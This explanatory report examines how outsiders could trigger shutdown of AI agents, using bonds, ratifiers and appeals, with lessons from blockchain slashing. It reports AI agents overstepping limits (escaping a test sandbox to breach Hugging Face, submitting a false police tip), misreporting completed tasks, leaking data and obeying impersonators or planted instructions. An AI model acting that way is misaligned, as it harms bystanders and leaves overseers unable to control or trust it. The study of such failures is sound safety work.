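# Third-party triggered shutdown for AI agents: bonds, ratification and appeals against griefing and collusion

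## Who can stop an AI agent, and why outsiders might be given the right

An AI agent is a computer system that receives a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with little further human involvement. For example, an agent can open a browser and buy groceries, where a chatbot would only write the shopping list. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists household purchases, travel arrangements and managing a company's whole sales pipeline as possible uses. Agents can also harm people who never chose to deal with them, and those people usually have no way to stop the agent.

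Third-party triggered shutdown would let someone who neither runs nor supplies an AI agent have it stopped after witnessing a violation of the rules it is supposed to follow. Nobody appears to have set up such a right for AI agents on any large scale. Most of the evidence about how it might work comes from blockchains, where strangers have for years accused one another of breaking rules with money at stake. For AI agents themselves, little exists beyond proposals.

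### Who holds the off switch today

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and bears the loss when it stops. Operators can end the program or take away the agent's passwords and payment cards, and they know what task they set and what the agent logged. The model provider, the company whose AI model does the agent's reasoning, can refuse further requests. It can see the model's input and output text, but often not what happened afterwards on other people's websites. A cloud host rents out the computers that run the agent's software. It can disconnect them, but it can hardly tell a fraudulent order from an honest one from network traffic and processor load. A government usually has to order one of these companies to act, and it relies on others to find out that something is wrong.

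*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given switch, who need not be the technology's developer or owner. Switches vary widely in reach. A network-level stop can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and an infrastructure-level stop can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader stops affect more bystanders. Some recent proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. An ordinary outsider controls none of these switches and sees only the agent's effects, but sometimes sees them before anyone else.

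Kolt doubts that it would be enough for the people in charge to watch more closely. Monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies when one party acts on another's behalf, may fail with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models during tests and internal use. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a browsing tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

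Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police web form to submit an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and one of them was about the murder. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A spam filter caught the tip, and no detective followed it up.

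Anthropic found the statement in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Nobody noticed the statement for 72 days, and the people affected didn't hear of it for 81, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

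A right to have the agent stopped would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because they did not know they had anything to complain about. Anthropic had both the information and the ability to stop the agent, so the case is a stronger reason for better monitoring at the company than for letting outsiders trigger a shutdown.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed its intruder much faster. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and went looking for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face dated 16 July, describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and how staff closed the holes, replaced stolen credentials,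 informed law enforcement and reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered it.

Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems but could not have them stopped at the source, where they kept running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents. It linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert, not anything Hugging Face had published. OpenAI began stopping the test runs shortly afterwards, about eight days after the break-in started. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of models had been shut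 down, although one more version was found on 29 July.

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. When the two companies compared notes three days later, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation, which meant the victim had a clue to the operator's identity. If that clue had appeared by the 16th, someone responsible for receiving such evidence, with the power to act on it, might have saved three days.

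OpenAI's staff also had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

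The decision of 27 June partly supports the main argument for giving outsiders a say in stopping an agent, which is that whoever holds the switch loses work when the agent stops, while strangers may suffer much of the harm if it continues. However, OpenAI's account does not suggest that the on-call staff were worried about losing work, and they may have misjudged what they saw. Outsiders also could not have seen a scan inside OpenAI's network, so an outside trigger could not have prevented the break-in, though it would have saved days in July. In both incidents, OpenAI was both the model's provider and its operator, and it had deliberately reduced the safeguards. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the setup that ChatGPT's users get. The two cases therefore do not show how often agents in ordinary commercial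 use would do such things.

### The procedure in six steps

In a hypothetical case, a wholesale firm's purchasing agent starts placing large orders with small suppliers and cancelling them once the goods are on the road, to push prices down. The suppliers together lose $5,000 an hour. Stopping the agent costs the firm, its operator, $200 an hour in late orders and staff time. One of the suppliers works out what is happening and wants the agent stopped.

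1. The supplier, as witness, reports the violation and hands over evidence. A witness is any outsider, human or AI, who reports a violation and asks for a stop.
2. The witness deposits a bond, a sum of money that the witness loses if the claim fails.
3. The executor puts the agent on hold, a temporary stop that lasts until somebody has decided the report. The executor is whoever can technically stop the agent and has agreed to act on a valid trigger. Here it might be the cloud host.
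4. A ratifier confirms or rejects the report. This can be a person, a committee, a jury or a machine.
5. The losing side may appeal.
6. The executor restarts the agent or stops it permanently.

Designers can vary this, for example by having someone check the evidence before the hold begins or by paying a reward to witnesses whose reports are upheld. Any version can stop an agent that committed no violation (a false stop) or leave a violating agent running (a missed violation). At the rates in the example, a false stop of a full day costs $4,800, which is less than the cost of one hour of a missed violation. At those rates, fast holds would be worth the money if every witness were honest.

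Griefing is using the procedure to harm someone, even at a loss to oneself. Suppose the supplier's story is a lie that a rival of the wholesale firm paid for. The rival puts up a $500 bond, the hold lasts 24 hours, and the ratifier then rejects the report. The rival loses $500 and the firm loses $4,800. The griefing factor is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's, here 9.6. When it is above 1, the victim loses more than the attacker. A rival with a bigger budget than the victim might find the attack worthwhile even at a factor below 1.

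Collusion corrupts the ratifier's decision, because both sides have a financial reason to bribe the ratifier. The guilty operator saves $200 for every hour that a bribed ratifier keeps the agent running, and the lying rival would pay for a confirmation that turns a one-day hold into a permanent stop. An operator could also have a friend file a weak report, so that the ratifier clears the agent before a serious witness comes along. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. A higher bond deters the rival, but it also keeps out the small supplier with a true complaint, so the operator doesn't need to bribe anybody.

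### When nobody can act

All six steps assume that the witness can find an executor who is able to act. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a shutdown may have to establish: where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that the stop worked. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have established even where the incident originated. To work for outsiders, a procedure therefore needs a way to trace an agent to an executor, which a bond and a jury do not provide.

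Some agents have no executor. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, pay for their own computing and run on machines contributed by volunteers around the world. Special hardware can prevent even a machine's owner from inspecting or tampering with the running program. On Spore.fun, a platform where agents spawn other agents and issue digital tokens to fund themselves, even the person who launched an agent cannot unilaterally control or terminate it. Hu and Rong see an accountability gap because responsibility is spread across designers, infrastructure providers and token holders, and no one clearly carries it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, but treats which of these threats are realistic as an open research question.

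Third-party triggered shutdown cannot reach such agents, but the boundary is not sharp. Hu and Rong place agents on a spectrum according to how strongly the underlying systems resist intervention, and several parties together might be able to stop an agent that no single party can. An agent that needs a commercial model provider or an ordinary bank account also depends on someone who can refuse service. Nobody can terminate a program that runs on a blockchain unless its developers wrote that power into the code before launch. An operator who wants to avoid outside triggers can leave that power out, so the procedure binds only operators who choose to accept it or whom a law, a marketplace or an insurer compels.

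### Why look to blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central owner. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators deposit money, the stake, for the right to confirm transactions. If a validator provably breaks the rules, the system takes part or all of its stake, which is called slashing. An optimistic rollup does its computing off the main blockchain, where it is cheaper, and posts the results and the transaction data to the main chain so that outsiders can redo the computation and check it. The results become final unless someone proves them wrong during the challenge period, which typically lasts several days. Whoever disputes a result is in much the same position as the witness in a shutdown procedure, and usually has to put up a bond as well.

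Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrencies let people create accounts and move funds without registration or identification, and that transfers are irreversible. Designers of cryptocurrency systems have had to assume that an accuser may be lying, may be a friend of the accused, or may be the accused under another name. A shutdown procedure open to the public would face the same kinds of accuser. Blockchains also leave public records, so anyone can count the accusations and penalties and see how long a dispute took. AI agents have no comparable public record, and outsiders know about the incidents of July 2026 largely because the companies decided to publish.

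The comparison is weakest at the first step. A validator who signs two conflicting versions of the record leaves two signatures that any computer can check instantly. The supplier in the example has evidence that is harder to verify: some emails, the cancelled orders and a theory about why the agent cancelled them.

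## What counts as proof of a violation

A witness's evidence is more convincing to a stranger when less of it has to be taken on trust. Two contradictory messages, both signed by the accused, require almost no trust. A computation that others can repeat ranks second, because checking it also requires the right model and the exact inputs. Signed logs of an agent's actions are weaker, because they show who wrote the log but not whether anything is missing from it. Testimony is the weakest because the stranger has only the witness's word.

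### Two signatures that contradict each other

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and anyone can check with the matching public key. On the Ethereum blockchain, validators sign every block of transactions they propose and every vote they cast for a block. Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* lists the four acts for which Ethereum slashes a validator. One is proposing two blocks for the same time slot, and the other three are ways of casting contradictory votes.

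Signing twice matters because the whole system depends on validators choosing one version of the record. *Part 2* of Edgington's book on Ethereum (2026) explains that without a penalty, a validator could build on every competing version at no cost. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes a system of deposits and votes designed to protect a blockchain against reversals. Suppose that a block becomes final once two thirds of the validators have voted for it, and that two conflicting blocks both become final. Two groups of two thirds overlap by at least one third (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3), so at least a third of the validators must have signed contradictory votes. Buterin's 2020 talk *Beyond 51% attacks* points out that the network can detect those contradictions and penalise the signers.

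A reporter can prove double-signing by submitting just the two messages. A program checks that the same key signed both and that their contents conflict, as with two different blocks for the same slot. Every computer that runs the check gets the same answer, so the system needs no judge. The reporter's identity and motives don't matter, because a liar cannot forge the second signature without stealing the key. *Dimensions of design space for data availability*, a forum post, calls this kind of misbehaviour "attributable" and treats the conflicting signatures as cryptographic proof in themselves.

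Helius describes a similar design for another blockchain, Solana. Anyone can submit two conflicting block fragments as proof, and the program accepts one report for each combination of validator and slot. Reports can arrive up to 432,000 slots after the event, so one honest observer is enough to report a violation, even if they notice it only afterward.

This works only for rules that a program can apply without interpretation. Helius notes that deliberately slow block production is much harder to punish automatically, because somebody has to decide whether it was deliberate. Similarly, if the wholesale firm's agent signed its orders and cancellations, the supplier could prove that the agent had cancelled forty orders after dispatch, but not that it had done so to push prices down. A marketplace could avoid this problem by banning more than a certain number of late cancellations, whatever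 the reason. Violations would then be easy to prove, but the rule would also penalize a firm that cancelled because its warehouse had burned down.

### The slashing record

By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings*, a public count of Ethereum penalties, listed 573 slashed validator keys in 151 events. One event can involve many keys because an operator can run thousands of validators, each with its own key. The largest event involved 77. Only 0.0033% of all blocks contained a slashing. Three companies account for 257 of the 573 keys: Kraken with 108, Bitcoin Suisse with 99 and Ankr with 50. Launchnodes had 20 and RockLogic 11, while people staking on their own had 227. Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse are also among the most frequent reporters of other validators' violations.

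SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) explains one of the larger slashing events. SSV is a system that spreads a validator's duties over several operators. At 13:17 UTC on 10 September 2025, SSV Labs detected the slashing of 39 validators belonging to Ankr. It contacted Ankr at 13:38, and by 13:45 Ankr had shut down all the affected operators. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that during maintenance it had mistakenly run a second copy of the validators outside SSV, and both copies were signing with the same keys. EthStaker (2025), a community group for people who run validators, also attributed that day's slashings to operator error, not faulty software.

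A single validator had been slashed about an hour and a half earlier. The blockchain showed two conflicting votes from it, but SSV's logs contained only one. SSV Labs concluded that the other vote came from outside its system and was still waiting for the validator's owner to explain it.

Rated gives dates but no causes, so its data can't show how many of the 151 events were errors and how many were attacks. This matters most for the large groups at Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, which make up more than a third of all slashed keys. The accounts that do give a cause point to accidents. One is Ankr's mistake. Helius describes another, in which a Solana validator's main and spare computers became active at the same time in September 2022 and produced conflicting blocks, triggering a network outage. Nobody was slashed, since Solana had no automatic slashing. Two explained accidents and one unexplained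 case are too few to estimate a rate, but the accidents show that a valid proof can implicate someone who meant no harm.

The 39 proofs against Ankr's validators were valid even though nobody had attacked anything, so proof of an act doesn't settle what the response should be. Ethereum deals with this partly by varying the size of the penalty. A slashed validator loses some money at once and has to leave. After 18 days it loses more, and this second penalty grows with the number of validators slashed in the same period of about 36 days. A lone mistake therefore costs fairly little, while a mass violation can cost the validators nearly all their stake, even if they only shared the same faulty setup.

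Helius reports a proposal for Solana that would go further and spare small incidents altogether. If validators with less than about 1% of the total stake commit a violation, they lose nothing. Above that, the fraction of their stake that they lose is

(3 × (share of stake in violation − 0.01))²

If 4.66% of the stake were in violation, the offenders would lose 1.2% of their money, and at 10% they would lose 7.3%. Beyond one third, where the violation endangers the whole network, they would lose everything. The formula bases the penalty on the danger to others rather than on intent, which no program can observe.

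Stopping an AI agent requires less proof than punishing it or its operator. Ankr needed to shut down its duplicate validators whether they were running by mistake or on purpose, because every further signature could have made things worse. For the same reason, a hold on an agent that is harming suppliers can be justified before anyone knows why it is doing so. Taking the operator's money or permanently banning the agent requires more than proof of the act, and undoing a mistaken penalty requires an appeal.

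### Repeating the computation

Many disputes about AI concern what a model computed. For example, a customer may suspect that a provider used a cheaper model than the one it sold. A checker could repeat the whole computation, but a large model needs hardware that a witness or jury is unlikely to have.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt an older idea, refereed delegation, to machine learning. A client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, there must be a first step at which both started from the same state and ended in different ones, and a referee with a modest computer only has to examine that step. The dispute runs as follows:

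1. Each provider saves snapshots of its work and sends the referee a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The referee finds the last snapshot on which both agree. The providers then repeat the stretch after it with more closely spaced snapshots, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training or inference step.
2. Such a step consists of many operations, for example matrix multiplications. The providers send fingerprints of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee picks the first operation on which they differ.
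3. If one provider used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the fingerprints and the client's description of the model reveal it. If both claim the same input but different outputs, the referee repeats that single operation.

With 20 snapshots in each round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the original job (1/20 + 1/400 + … = 1/19). The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of the entire computation would take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. Their referee method finds the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them lie, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a wrong result.

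Optimistic rollups settle disputes over ordinary programs in much the same way. Allen and colleagues note that the rollup version adds work to every memory write, making it unsuitable for complex machine-learning computations. The larger difficulty is that two honest providers may get different results.

### When honest computers disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, split huge sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. A tiny difference can change which word a model picks next, and everything after that word may then differ.

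*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input on a GPU, of which 16 matched the original output word for word. A referee who required identical output would have wrongly counted the other four honest runs as violations. *Hawkeye* (2026) also concludes that comparing an auditor's output with the original is not enough, because a correct computation may still fail to match.

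Providers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the operations. *EigenAI* (2026) does this because it settles disputes by comparing outputs, so a single differing bit would make an honest provider look dishonest. Arun and colleagues built a library of reproducible operations for the same purpose, but it slowed models down. A model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to produce its output on one type of high-end GPU, and a model with 1 billion parameters took 58% to 218% longer, depending on the GPU. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid much of the slowdown by generating text at normal speed, checking it with the operations in a fixed order, and going back whenever the check gives a different result.

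Fixing the order works best when everyone uses the same equipment. According to *DiFR* (2025), a checker can then run the model once and check for an exact match. *DiFR* predicts checkers will still need statistical tests that tolerate harmless differences across different chips and software.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts any result that rounding could explain. It uses two kinds of limit, one based on the largest rounding error theoretically possible for an operation and the other on how far honest runs differ across several types of GPU. The measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for models that generate text. In tests on four models, they flagged no honest run and let no deliberate manipulation through. With the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% of the attacks on one language model succeeded.

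However, applying the tighter limits in a final dispute requires a small committee with an honest majority. A program can apply the theoretical limit by itself, so designers have to choose between an automatic decision that misses some manipulation and a better decision by people or machines that someone might bribe. The method also assumes that the model's weights, its internal numbers, are public, which would exclude many commercial models unless their providers gave checkers access.

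A cryptographic proof can let others check a model's output while its weights stay secret, but producing one can be slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, producing and proving one output of a model with 70 billion parameters took 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. But the proof covered only five of the computation's 163 parts. If a provider had tampered with one part and the five were drawn at random, the check would have had about a 3% chance of detecting it.

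Many AI systems also choose their words partly at random, and careful arithmetic does not remove this randomness. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets in which agents hire one another, acknowledges that an auditor cannot prove an output wrong by repeating such a run. It relies instead on reputation and the deterrent of losing a good history, and leaves a procedure for judging output quality to future work.

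In the wholesale example, even a perfect repetition could show only that a particular model, given particular emails and prices, produced the instruction to cancel. This would help if the operator denied that its agent had sent the cancellation, but it would not show whether the cancellation broke a rule. To run the repetition, the supplier would also need the agent's inputs, which only the operator and the model provider are likely to have.

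### Logs and testimony

A signed log can supply some of those inputs. The signature shows who wrote the log and that nobody has altered it since. *AGNT2* partly provides a shared log by having an agent that hires another publish the full request before the work begins, so that neither can later dispute what the request was. But a log covers only what passes through the system that writes it. SSV's logs for the single slashed validator were apparently accurate but contained only one of its two votes. An operator could hide an agent's questionable actions by running them through a channel that keeps no log.

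An agent's account of its own conduct is closer to testimony than to a log. Records from the email server, the bank or the marketplace are stronger evidence, because the agent does not write them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week exercise in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task while the system it was working on showed otherwise. One agent reported deleting a secret, but its owner could still see the email containing the secret in the online mailbox.

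Testimony has become easier to invent. The false statement that reached the Philadelphia police came from an AI model with no grudge against anyone. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that tried to delete a message containing a secret. The secret was an invented password, and the researcher who had shared it had asked for its deletion. Another agent put the agent that tried to delete it on an "arrests" list for "credential theft". The accusation had some basis in fact, but it left out the researcher's request, which made the act harmless.

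People can also misread what they see. The owner of two agents in the study noticed them replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. This was a false stop by someone with full access to both agents, and an outsider would have known much less.

A second witness helps only if it is independent of the first. When a researcher sent two of the agents a false claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both correctly rejected it, and each took the other's verdict as confirmation. But both had relied on the same chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. Ten AI witnesses that run on the same model and read the same message may provide little more evidence than one.

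### "It did not respond"

Some complaints allege that an agent failed to act. Suppose a supplier reports that a wholesale firm's agent ignored five requests to stop, and the firm replies that no requests arrived. An outsider cannot tell which account is true, because there is no answer either way.

When a message fails to get through, an observer cannot tell whether the speaker never sent it or the listener ignored it. Buterin calls this speaker-listener fault equivalence. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* gives an example from Ethereum. A validator may send its vote too late, or the producer of the next block may leave out a vote that arrived on time, but the protocol can detect only that the vote is missing.

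This limits what penalties can achieve. Suppose the rules take $100 from the accused and $50 from the accuser whenever someone reports a missing answer. The rules can't adjust these amounts to whoever is at fault, because a false report looks the same as a true one. A false accuser then loses $50 to cost the accused $100, a griefing factor of 2. A party that deliberately stays silent loses $100 to cost the accuser $50, a factor of 0.5. Whatever the amounts, the two factors are reciprocals, so they can't both be below 1, and equal penalties make both exactly 1.

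Equal penalties also have a drawback, which Buterin discussed in the forum post *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*. Attackers who control at least half the validators can block everyone else's messages, making the victims appear offline. Penalising both groups then punishes the victims too. Since nobody has to be a validator, attackers can keep up a low-level attack until honest validators leave, and then attack the smaller group that remains. Penalising only those who appear offline spares the attackers. Buterin suggested penalising both sides for minor faults. For severe ones, he would limit the losses of those who appear online and let users decide which version of the blockchain to follow.

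Receipts can reduce the problem. In the same discussion, Buterin proposed that validators sign an acknowledgement for each message they receive and lose their deposit if they then leave that message out. A dishonest validator could refuse to sign, which would look suspicious, but the only evidence would again be a missing answer. Another participant pointed out that someone could block their own messages and blame innocent validators, but offered no solution.

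For AI agents, a neutral mailbox that signs and dates every complaint might work better. Its records could show that the supplier's request arrived on Monday and that no reply had passed through by Wednesday. Everyone would have to trust the mailbox, and the deadline would have to allow for ordinary delays. The methods for detecting censorship in Buterin's 2020 talk have the same weakness, because they work only if messages normally arrive within a known time. Without such an arrangement, a missing reply is a poor reason to stop an agent, though it does justify making enquiries.

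### Witnesses who provoke the violation

An AI agent may act on messages from strangers, so a witness can cause a violation, collect genuine evidence of it and request a shutdown. A stranger can't get a validator to sign twice this way, because its software follows fixed rules.

*Agents of Chaos* shows how far this can go. The agents in the study had their own email accounts, chat access, files and the ability to run commands, and each had an owner, who was in effect its operator. The researchers who approached them often had no authority over them at all. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, several of which could have served as evidence against an innocent owner:

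- A researcher who claimed to be in a hurry obtained a list of 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher.
- An agent refused to give out a Social Security number on request, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.
- An agent followed instructions from a document that an outsider could edit. It removed people from a chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

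Some outsiders also got an agent to disable itself. The researcher who had shared the invented password kept pressing the agent to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its entire email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. In another case, a researcher complained that the agent had published people's names without their consent and rejected every remedy it offered. The agent eventually agreed to leave the chat server and refused to answer other users, until its owner told it to stay. A third researcher pretended to be the owner in a new conversation, and the agent accepted orders to shut down and delete its memory and settings.

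In these three cases, outsiders achieved something close to a shutdown without evidence, a bond or a ratifier. A griefer who can do that has little reason to use a formal procedure. An operator who accepts third-party triggered shutdown should therefore also ensure that the agent forwards demands to stop to the executor instead of simply obeying them.

Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures happen but did not try to measure how often. The software they used was not meant for agents that talk to many people, and their setup departed from its security advice. The agents also withstood several attacks. They refused to forge the sender of an email, alter stored messages or pass on hidden instructions to other agents.

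But an accuser needs only one success. The agent with the editable document refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied in every case. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The accuser can then submit the successful attempt and omit the other 99.

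Signatures don't help against provoked violations, because the evidence is real. If a rival of the wholesale firm tricks the purchasing agent into cancelling forty orders, the signed cancellations are as valid as any others. The conversation that led to them would expose the trick. A procedure could require witnesses to hand over records of all their earlier contact with the agent, and let the operator respond with the agent's incoming messages. A careful rival would use another account or a helper for the provocation, so the operator's record is probably the better safeguard, if the operator keeps one and the ratifier has reason to believe it.

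Some provoked violations should still count. *Agents of Chaos* describes violations that researchers provoked on purpose, and an agent that gives private emails to a friendly tester will probably give them to a thief. Such a report can justify a hold until the operator has fixed the weakness. It is a much worse reason to penalise the operator or pay the witness, since a reward would let people earn money by causing the violations they report.

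## How large a witness's bond should be

A hold may begin before anyone has checked the evidence, so even a worthless report can stop an agent for several hours. The bond has to deter a rival from lying without discouraging a supplier from making a true complaint.

### Comparing the two sides' losses

Suppose a false report puts the wholesale firm's agent on hold for six hours. At $200 an hour, the firm loses $1,200. If the liar forfeits a bond of $300, the griefing factor is 1,200 / 300 = 4. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* credits the measure to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In *The Triangle of Harm*, Buterin (2019) says one Ethereum design is meant to cap this ratio for every category of attack.

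A designer can calculate the factor without knowing why anyone would attack. Motive matters only afterwards, because when the factor is low, an attacker needs a large outside gain to make the attack worthwhile.

*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* describes another delay that people can buy, besides holds. It occurs in public lists on blockchains, where anyone can add an entry by paying a deposit. A challenger also pays a deposit, a vote decides the dispute, and the loser forfeits their deposit. An attacker who is willing to lose the deposit can challenge an entry that plainly belongs on the list and keep it off while the vote runs.

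Delays can also spread. Bitcoin's Lightning Network passes payments along a chain of intermediaries, and a recipient who stops responding ties up everyone's money until a time limit expires. The griefing factor therefore grows with the length of the chain. If twelve warehouses were waiting for the purchasing agent's orders and each lost $100 during the hold, the total loss would be $2,400 and the griefing factor would be 8.

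Raising the bond to $1,200 would lower the factor for the firm's own loss to 1, but that may still not deter a rival who gains more from the hold than the firm loses.

### Deterring a liar who profits

Suppose the rival uses the six hours to buy a scarce shipment that both firms wanted, and earns $3,000 from it. The rival keeps this gain, G, even if the ratifier rejects the report the next day. If the ratifier exposes a false report with probability s, the rival can expect to lose s times the bond B. The expected profit is

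G − sB

and it is negative only if B is greater than G/s. With G = $3,000 and s = 0.9, the bond must exceed about $3,333.

This is eleven times the original bond. If the rival forfeits it, the griefing factor is 0.36. A bond of $1,200, equal to the firm's loss, would have left the rival with an expected profit of $1,920.

The ratifier's accuracy matters as much as the attacker's gain. The bond has to exceed $6,000 if the ratifier exposes only half of all false reports, and $30,000 if it exposes one in ten. No bond can deter a rival who has bribed the ratifier and is certain to win.

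G, the attacker's gain from a stop, is hard to estimate because the attacker hides it. The operator may know what a stop would be worth to its competitors, but it has a reason to exaggerate, since a larger bond would deter witnesses. A marketplace that hosts many agents could set standard bonds by type of business, but these would be too low for some attacks and too high for some honest witnesses.

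### Keeping honest witnesses

An honest witness can lose too, because the ratifier may misread the evidence or the witness may have misread the agent. Suppose the supplier has an 80% chance of being upheld and spends $200 on collecting evidence. The supplier gets the bond back if the report succeeds. If p is the chance of success, c the cost and R the reward, the expected result is

pR − (1 − p)B − c

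With a bond of $3,333 and no reward, the supplier loses $867 on average. To break even, the supplier needs a reward of (200 + 0.2 × 3,333) / 0.8, or about $1,083.

The reward has to rise steeply as the evidence becomes less certain:

| Chance of being upheld | Average loss without a reward | Reward needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | $367 | $386 |
| 80% | $867 | $1,083 |
| 60% | $1,533 | $2,556 |
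| 50% | $1,867 | $3,733 |
| 30% | $2,533 | $8,444 |

A witness with two contradictory signatures would fall above the top row of the table, and the bond would hardly affect them. The supplier, whose evidence is some cancelled orders and a theory about the agent's purpose, might fall near the bottom.

A large reward also attracts liars. If the ratifier exposes 90% of false reports, the other 10% collect the reward, so the bond has to be higher than G/s. Solving both conditions for the 80% witness gives a bond of about $3,457 and a reward of $1,114. For a witness with a 50% chance, the bond is $3,800 and the reward is $4,200. At 20%, they rise to $6,200 and $25,800. At 10%, no combination works, because the ratifier is as likely to uphold a false report as a true one. In general, a bond and reward can satisfy both conditions only if p is greater than 1 − s.

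Some witnesses would report without a reward because they want the harm to stop. If twenty suppliers share a loss of $5,000 an hour equally, a six-hour hold saves each of them $1,500. With an 80% chance of success, reporting costs $867 on average, which is less than each supplier saves. At 50%, the average cost rises to $1,867, so no single supplier would report just to save money, even though the hold would save the twenty of them $30,000 in total.

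### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. Borrowers lock up other cryptocurrencies as collateral and receive Dai, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Holders of another token, MKR, vote on how the system runs. For several years, a minority of them could also shut it down by destroying enough of their own tokens.

Holders sent MKR to the Emergency Shutdown Module, a program that permanently destroyed the tokens. Once the total reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Lending then stopped, the system froze the collateral prices, and holders of Dai could exchange it for a share of the collateral after a waiting period. MakerDAO's *How New Blockchain Apps Make It Easier To Use DeFi* (2021) gives the first proposed threshold as 50,000 MKR, a significant amount but intentionally less than a majority. MakerDAO's *ESM*, the module's technical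 documentation, lists its uses as stopping a malicious majority and stopping thieves from exploiting a critical bug.

These holders were part-owners of the system, not outsiders like the supplier. But they could stop it against the majority's wishes, and their bond was unusually harsh because they lost their tokens even if the shutdown was justified or the total never reached the threshold. A copy of the operational manual, *Emergency Shutdown*, suggests refunding them when the system restarts after an attack, and excluding anyone responsible for an unwarranted shutdown. But nobody could promise a refund in advance, because the remaining holders would decide whether to give one.

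At a governance call in October 2021, summarised in *G&R #163 Snippet*, participants discussed raising the threshold to 150,000 MKR but worried that holders might then be unable to trigger a shutdown quickly enough. They also noted that someone might profit from triggering one by betting on a fall in the price of MKR. In May 2022, MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022) put to a vote an increase from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR, which took effect.

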